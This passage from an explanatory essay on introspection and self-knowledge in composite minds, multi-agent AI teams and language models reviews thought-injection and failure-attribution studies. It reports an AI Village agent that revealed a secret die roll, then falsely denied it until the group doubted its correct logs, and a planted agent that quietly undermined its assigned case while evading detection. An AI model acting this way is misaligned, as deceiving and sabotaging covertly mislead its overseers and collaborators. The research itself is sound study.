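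By the same reasoning, a company that surveyed its staff would be introspecting, if it had a mind. But for the company to gain self-knowledge, the result has to reach more than the part that asked for it. If the survey stays in the personnel director's desk, the director has learned something about the staff, but the company does not seem to have learned anything about itself. Similarly, the robots' answers give the larger mind self-knowledge only if they spread beyond Aleph and affect how the whole system thinks and acts.

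### Does the number of minds have to be definite?

All this assumes that the number of minds in a system can be indefinite. Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue for this by imagining systems that are clearly separate minds being connected bit by bit until they are clearly one mind. It would be surprising if a single extra bit of connection turned 201 minds into one, so at some stages in between, the number is probably indefinite. The argument assumes that the right kind of connection determines the number of minds. It also assumes that boundaries that seem vague really are vague, whereas some philosophers think such boundaries are sharp but nobody can know where they lie.

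One reply is that gradual causes can have sudden effects. Water cools steadily and then freezes at 0 °C, and a beam bends a little more with each added gram until it snaps. Perhaps a system with slowly growing connections also reorganizes all at once, changing how perception, memory and action work. Schwitzgebel and Nelson accept that this could happen, but see no reason to expect it in every possible design, or exactly at the point where many minds become one. They add that even sudden changes in nature usually have brief borderline stages.

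Evidence from real brains doesn't rule out the reply. The split-brain patient BT had nearly normal synchronization between his hemispheres with only a small remnant of his corpus callosum. This would be expected if most of the change in synchronization happened abruptly at a low level of connection, but it would also fit a steep, smooth rise. Too few patients have been scanned to tell which is right. Even a clear jump in synchronization would not show that the number of minds had jumped at the same point.

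Another reply is that consciousness can't be indefinite, even if everything else about the system changes smoothly. Either there is something it is like to be robot A1 or there isn't, so the number of subjects of experience is always a whole number. Schwitzgebel and Nelson point out that, on this view, two systems could differ by one tiny connection and behave in virtually the same way, yet one would contain 201 streams of experience and the other only one. Aleph and the robots would also give almost identical answers about their mental states in both systems. So even if there were a sharp line, no one could tell from the system's reports about itself when it had crossed it.

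Overlapping minds cause more trouble for this reply. Imagine that all 200 robots share a box that does nearly all their thinking and produces 999,999 experiences. Each robot also produces one experience of its own, such as a faint circle at the edge of its vision. A prankster has a switch that turns these private experiences off.

If turning them off merges the 200 minds into one, a barely noticeable change in experience removes 199 minds, and the prankster can bring them back by flicking the switch again. If the minds don't merge, the same hardware produces exactly the same experiences in all 200, so nothing in those experiences distinguishes one mind from another.

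These consequences are strange but not contradictory, and someone who finds half-present experience even stranger can accept them. Accepting them would settle whether a query from Aleph to A3 counted as introspection, since there would always be a definite answer about whose mind A3's figure belonged to. It would not affect how quickly A3 replied, how accurate the reply was, or what the rest of the system could do with it, all of which can vary smoothly whatever is true of consciousness.

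Schwitzgebel and Nelson think the number of minds may be indefinite in some real cases too. Their candidates include split-brain patients, the octopus, and the Hogan twins, sisters born with joined heads and overlapping brains. The split-brain patient LB counted silently to name numbers flashed to his right hemisphere. This was introspection if he had one mind, and communication if he had two. If the number of minds was indefinite, his counting was not clearly either, although it still gave him the right answer.

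## Self-knowledge in language models and systems of AI agents

Nobody has built Aleph and its robots, but engineers do build systems in which several AI models work together, and they can record every message between the parts. Such systems are plainly composite, but it is less clear whether a single neural network is. Lee and colleagues' theorem allows many ways of dividing a network's behaviour among subagents, and a division that fits the behaviour may match nothing inside the network. The questions about self-knowledge are whether one program in a team of agents can find out what another did, and whether a single network's reports about itself depend on the internal states they describe.

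### An agent that denied its own memory loss

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text. It can take in only a limited amount of text at once, usually a few hundred thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). It keeps no other record of a conversation, so the software around it resends the whole conversation with every new message. When the conversation gets too long, a separate process often replaces it with a summary, a step engineers call compaction.

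Waites (2026), in *The Agent That Doesn’t Know Itself*, describes a system that does this with two parts. One is an agent that talks to the user. The other, which Waites calls a homunculus, receives a running count of the agent's tokens. When the count passes a threshold, the homunculus does the following, waiting for an acknowledgement after each command to the agent:

1. It pauses the agent.
2. It requests the contents of the agent's memory.
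3. It has another language model summarise them.
4. It replaces the agent's memory with the summary.
5. It lets the agent resume.

These commands travel over a control channel, separate from the conversation that the agent's language model reads.

In one test, Waites set the threshold to zero, so that a single message triggered compaction. The logs showed that the summarising model had reduced 3,404 tokens to 541. When Waites asked the agent whether it had experienced compaction, it correctly explained what compaction was but said it hadn't happened yet. The agent agreed that its memory contained a summary and described it accurately. When Waites asked how the summary had got there, the agent said the system had provided it as a briefing at the start of the conversation. When Waites questioned it further, the agent insisted that the summary was not evidence of compaction.

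To recognise what had happened, the agent would have needed to remember the time before it had a summary, but compaction had deleted that memory. A briefing and a compacted conversation can look the same to an agent that sees only the resulting text. The agent was right that the system had provided the summary, but it guessed plausibly but wrongly about when and why, much as the split-brain patient did about the shovel.

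Waites corrected the mistake by adding one line to the information that the agent received with each message, giving the number of compactions so far. With the same model and prompts, the agent now answered that there had been one. The missing fact was a single bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question, and the homunculus had it all along. The agent could not have recovered it by thinking harder about the summary, because nothing it received distinguished the two possibilities.

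The counter did not let the agent observe itself. If the counter had broken and shown zero, the agent would probably have gone on denying the compaction, and anyone else who read the counter would have known as much as the agent did. The count also does not show what the summary left out. Waites imagines a user who mentions a gambling problem and then talks about sport for four hours. Compaction may keep the sport and drop the problem, so that the chatbot later gives betting tips. The chatbot could learn from a counter that its memory was incomplete, but not that the gambling problem was missing. Waites's remedy is to "pin" important documents, so that the homunculus copies them word for word into the new memory.

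An accurate record also helps only if the agents trust it. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes a game played in the AI Village, a long-running project in which AI agents, now 27 of them, work together and share a group chat. Each agent secretly rolled a die every day, and any agent that rolled a one had to sneak a reference to an egg into the group's code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned in the public chat that it had rolled a one, then denied having revealed anything. When another agent produced the timestamped logs, Sonnet insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with the chat. Some agents couldn't find the message, and the agent that had first noticed it apologised for spreading unverified information. By the end of the day, the group doubted its own records, which were correct.

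This is an anecdote from a field report, so it doesn't show how often such things happen. Unlike Waites's agent, the Village agents had access to the evidence, but they gave more weight to a confident denial.

### Finding the agent that failed

When a team of agents fails, we can ask which agent caused the failure and when. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failures from 127 systems of language-model agents. They call a mistake decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have turned the failure into a success. If a failure has several such mistakes, they choose the earliest.

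A language model that read the logs of failed teams of agents named the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases at best, and the decisive step in only 14.2%. Since many of these teams have just three agents, random guessing would often do quite well at naming the agent. The task was also hard for three human experts, who spent 84 hours labelling the failures and were unsure about 15–30% of their labels.

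Newer models are much better at finding the decisive step in a failure. In the original study, the best method found it in under 9% of failures in the long logs of a hand-built team. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 on logs of this kind, and 52% for GPT-5.6 Terra on shorter logs from automatically generated teams. The comparison is rough because the newer study apparently used only 28 of the long logs, judging from the reported percentages.

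Even a better judge can't recover information missing from the log, and the original logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that this makes at least 21% of the failures impossible to attribute reliably. They recorded 220 new failures in full, including every agent's inputs and the system's settings. A judge that could search these records named the right agent 66% of the time and the right step 30%. Without the inputs and settings, these fell to 54% and 17%. Letting the judge rerun the system from a suspect step, to see what would have changed, raised step accuracy to 33%.

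An agent that coordinates a team often sees the other agents' answers but not all the information they worked from. It may then have a fair idea of which agent failed but a much worse idea of where the work went wrong.

### Asking the members

The members of a team have information about their own work, so they might be better than an outsider at finding the source of a fault. Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *POIROT* on several systems, including a team of 12 agents that makes financial trades. They secretly introduced one fault into each trading session, such as an invented corporate scandal, and asked the agents which of 15 components was faulty. The table shows how often different methods found the faulty component with each of three language models. In each column, the same model played the outside judge and all the agents.

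| Method | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One outside judge reads everything | 54% | 33% | 40% |
| Agents vote privately from their logs | 83% | 67% | 37% |
| Each agent first writes a review of the session, then votes | 85% | 83% | 67% |
| Agents also read one another's reviews before voting | 36% | 34% | 54% |
| Agents also question one another before voting | 67% | 48% | 50% |

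Voting after a private review did better than the outside judge with all three models. Part of the advantage may come from how Dellibarda Varela and colleagues counted the votes. Their tally always produced one culprit, which was the right number, while an agent or judge that named an innocent component along with the culprit got no credit.

Sharing the reviews did the most to hinder the agents in identifying the culprit. The trading data contained a harmless oddity, financial results dated after the day of the simulated trade, and most reviews mentioned it. An agent voting alone usually named whatever it considered most serious. After reading that other agents had noticed the oddity, it often added the analyst who handled those data to its vote. Many agents still voted for the real culprit, but the analyst now got at least as many votes.

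The agents therefore came closer to a shared model of the team, but that model was less accurate. On shorter logs from other teams, sharing also increased agreement but made little difference to accuracy, so agreement isn't always harmful. It is dangerous when one conspicuous but irrelevant fact can spread to every agent.

Nearly every method did poorly at detecting one kind of fault. In some sessions, the agent responsible for arguing for an investment appeared to do so while undermining the case. The full procedure, including questioning, identified this agent in only 3 of 51 sessions. An agent that produces the expected kind of message can be hard to catch even when the other agents are looking for the faulty one.

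### Information that a network does not report

Zheng and colleagues also found that a judge can contain information that its answers leave out. They studied seven small open models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect. They trained a simple classifier to find the failing step from a model's activations, which are the numbers that each of its layers produces as it processes text. With a 7-billion-parameter model called Qwen, the classifier found the right step in 48% of the short logs, while the model's own answers were right in 14% at best.

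They then tried to connect the information to the answer. Some components of the network, called attention heads, tended to focus on the failing step, while other heads strongly influenced which step number the model gave. Passing the second group the step that most of the first group focused on raised Qwen's accuracy to 30%.

The classifier may have supplied some of the skill itself, because it learned from logs in which experts had marked the failing step and could have picked up, for instance, that certain kinds of step often fail. The researchers also used marked examples to choose the attention heads, and the information concerned a team's log, not the network's own state. Still, the improvement after the new connection suggests that a network can give a wrong answer even when it has the information for a right one.

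### Injecting a thought

A language model's answers about its internal states are weak evidence that it can observe them, because it could be imitating the many descriptions of introspection in its training text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) avoids this problem by changing the internal state and checking whether the model's report changes with it. The split-brain experimenters did something similar when they supplied the reason for a choice themselves.

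Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, tested several of its Claude models as follows:

1. Ask the model to talk about a word, such as "dust", and record its activations just before it answers. Subtract the average activations for other words, which leaves a pattern that represents dust.
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject thoughts into its activations and will do so on some trials.
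3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought, while adding the pattern to its activations.
4. Count a success only if the model gives a coherent answer, reports an injection and identifies the concept, and does the reporting before it mentions the word.

The last condition matters because a model that had started writing about dust could infer the injection from its own words, as any reader could.

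Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the layer and strength of injection that worked best. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. If its true false-alarm rate were 3%, it would complete 100 such trials without a false alarm only about 5% of the time, so guessing is a poor explanation of the successes. The injections also did not make the model answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

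The models still failed in most trials. In one, Lindsey injected "ocean", and the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best of the models tested, so newer models may do better. The successful trials confirm only that the model detected something and named it correctly. Lindsey warns that the model may have invented its descriptions of how the injection felt.

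Another experiment tested whether a model can tell its own words from words that someone else inserted into its response. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked which word came to mind and forced the answer to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When Lindsey later asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. But if Lindsey injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the forced answer, the model more often said it had meant the word, and it made up a reason for thinking of it. Injecting the pattern after the answer had no such effect.

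The model apparently used a trace of its earlier state to decide whether the word was its own. So its report did depend on an internal state, but its belief about the past was false because the trace was fake. The reason it invented resembles the explanations people gave for photographs they hadn't chosen.

### How a model says it adds

A language model's report of how it did a calculation can be wrong even when nobody has interfered with the model. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some parts of the network estimated the sum while others, working in parallel, determined that the last digit must be 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the standard school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

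The school method gives the right answer, and it is what most people would guess if they saw only the question and the result. The model's account of its own working was therefore no better than an outsider's. It had learned to add separately from learning how people explain addition. Lindsey accordingly requires that a report be accurate and depend on the state it describes, and the report about addition fails to meet at least the first requirement.

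### Does a model know itself better than others know it?

A correct self-report may also need no special access. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses words. A model can often judge its temperature correctly after writing a sentence, but *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) recounts that a different model given the same prompt and sentence judges it just as well. Both models can find the evidence in the text.

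In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained language models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained other models to predict the same behaviour. The models predicted themselves better than the others did. Binder and colleagues took this as evidence that models have privileged access to information about themselves, which outsiders lack.

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage without such training. In one of their tasks, a model must name a particular word, such as the fourth, in the answer it would give to a question, without first writing out the answer. In another, it must predict which option it would choose in an ethical dilemma if it reasoned at length. Across the tasks, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021).

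There are two reasons to interpret this cautiously. First, Lindsey reports that Song and colleagues found that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves. A model is most similar to itself, and the researchers found no further advantage in self-prediction after accounting for similarity. Second, a model may predict its answer by working it out internally and then reporting only the part it needs. Outsiders can't do that without a copy of the model, so it is a kind of privileged access, but it doesn't require a model of how the network reaches its answers. The delivery robot's navigation module could use the same method to predict that it would announce a low battery, even if it had no information that the parcel had slipped.

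### What would count as introspection

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set a higher standard for introspection. They require that a report depend on internal states in a way the input alone can't explain, and that the network represent something *about* those states. Dependence on activations isn't enough, because all of a network's answers depend on them, including its judgement of whether a film review is positive, which nobody calls introspection.

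Singh and colleagues applied this standard to a test by Ji-An and colleagues, in which a model reads sentences with labels derived from its own activations, then predicts the labels of new sentences. Models do this better than chance, but they may not need access to their activations to do so. Simple classifiers that Singh and colleagues trained on the words of the sentences, before the network had processed them, did as well as the models or better. When Singh's team removed the connection between the labels and the meaning of the sentences, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label.

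This explains the original result without assuming that models have access to their internal states. It doesn't show that they lack such access, because a model might not use information about its activations when the sentences already give the answer. The second half of the experiment is stronger evidence against access, because the labels still described the model's activations but the model could no longer predict them.

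Singh and colleagues ran Lindsey's experiment on open models, because only Anthropic has access to Claude's activations. They added a kind of trial in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept but nobody changed its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B at first behaved like Claude, with few false alarms and a fair number of detections. But they also reported injected thoughts in these trials, where only the prompt had changed. They still failed to tell the two kinds of trial apart when given a third option, that someone had manipulated the text.

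Singh and colleagues conclude that these models may be detecting something unusual, rather than detecting that someone has altered their activations. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever certain numbers were too large would also pass Lindsey's yes-or-no test, without representing those numbers as its own states.

The objection is strong against the claim that models recognise tampering, but weaker against the claim that they can detect what is in their activations, because a strange prompt changes the activations too. Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine monitor might detect what a state contained without detecting where it came from, much as a person can know a tune is in their head without knowing whether they just heard it on the radio. In Lindsey's main test, Claude also had to name the concept, which a mechanism that only signalled an anomaly couldn't do.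 But Singh and colleagues cite a study by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald in which models detected an injection without being able to identify its content, so the ability to name it may not be general.

### Later tests and training

Experiments from the second half of 2026 support parts of both positions. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that in small models, an injection makes "yes" more likely whatever the question is. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect on the question about injected thoughts almost exactly matched the effect on factual questions whose answer was "no". Yes-or-no questions therefore can't test introspection in such models. Two other tests, which this bias couldn't affect, still showed some introspection in models with at least 2 or 3 billion parameters, and it generally increased with size.

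*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) addresses the concern that a model's report of an internal state can be correct without depending on that state. Researchers trained models to report simple internal signals and checked that the reports depended on those signals. They also found that the components that detect anomalies help to report signals that arise naturally in the network. This weakens the contrast between detecting an anomaly and introspecting, because one mechanism could contribute to both. But the results don't show whether models have privileged access without the extra training. To test that, the researchers suggest training a different model to predict the first model's responses and checking whether it does equally well.

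Training can thus create a connection that a network previously lacked or didn't use. This is more flexible than Waites's counter, since the network learns to read the signal itself, but it has the same limitation, because a model trained to report one signal may not be able to report another.

### One self-model or several?

None of these experiments tests for subagents. When Claude names an injected concept, information has passed from one stage of the network to its answer, but this doesn't require any stage to have goals. The experiments do provide some evidence about whether a network uses one model of itself for different purposes.

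Lindsey's results suggest that self-knowledge in language models depends on several mechanisms. Opus 4.1 was best at detecting injected thoughts when the injection was about two-thirds of the way through its layers. Injections there had little effect on whether it accepted a forced word as its own, which depended most on a layer just past the middle. Lindsey also describes earlier research that found a separate mechanism for judging whether the model knows of a person or thing, which appears to operate apart from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about it. Naphade and colleagues found that a model that does well on one of their tasks does not reliably do well on the others.

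Each of these findings has another possible explanation. Several mechanisms could use the same self-model at different stages, and the tasks differ in ways unrelated to self-knowledge. For example, a model may fail to identify the fourth word it would say because it is bad at counting, even if it has the relevant self-knowledge.

Language models also seem to know some lasting facts about themselves better than their passing states. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using randomly chosen weights for different considerations, and the models could then report those weights quite accurately. Singh and colleagues point out that the reports may come from stored knowledge rather than from observing a decision as it happens. Such knowledge is like a read-only chip with the robot's wiring diagram, except that the network acquired it through training. A model could have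 accurate knowledge of this kind without knowing what its activations currently contain.

Researchers could run a stronger test of whether a model has a single self-model by changing one internal state and asking several questions about it. For example, they could inject the concept "bread" into the model's internal state, then ask what it was thinking about, what it expected to say next and whether it had meant to say "bread" a moment ago. If all three answers depended on one self-model, disabling the part of the network that held it should disrupt all three without affecting the model's answers to ordinary questions about bread. Researchers should be able to disrupt one answer without affecting the other two if separate mechanisms produced them.
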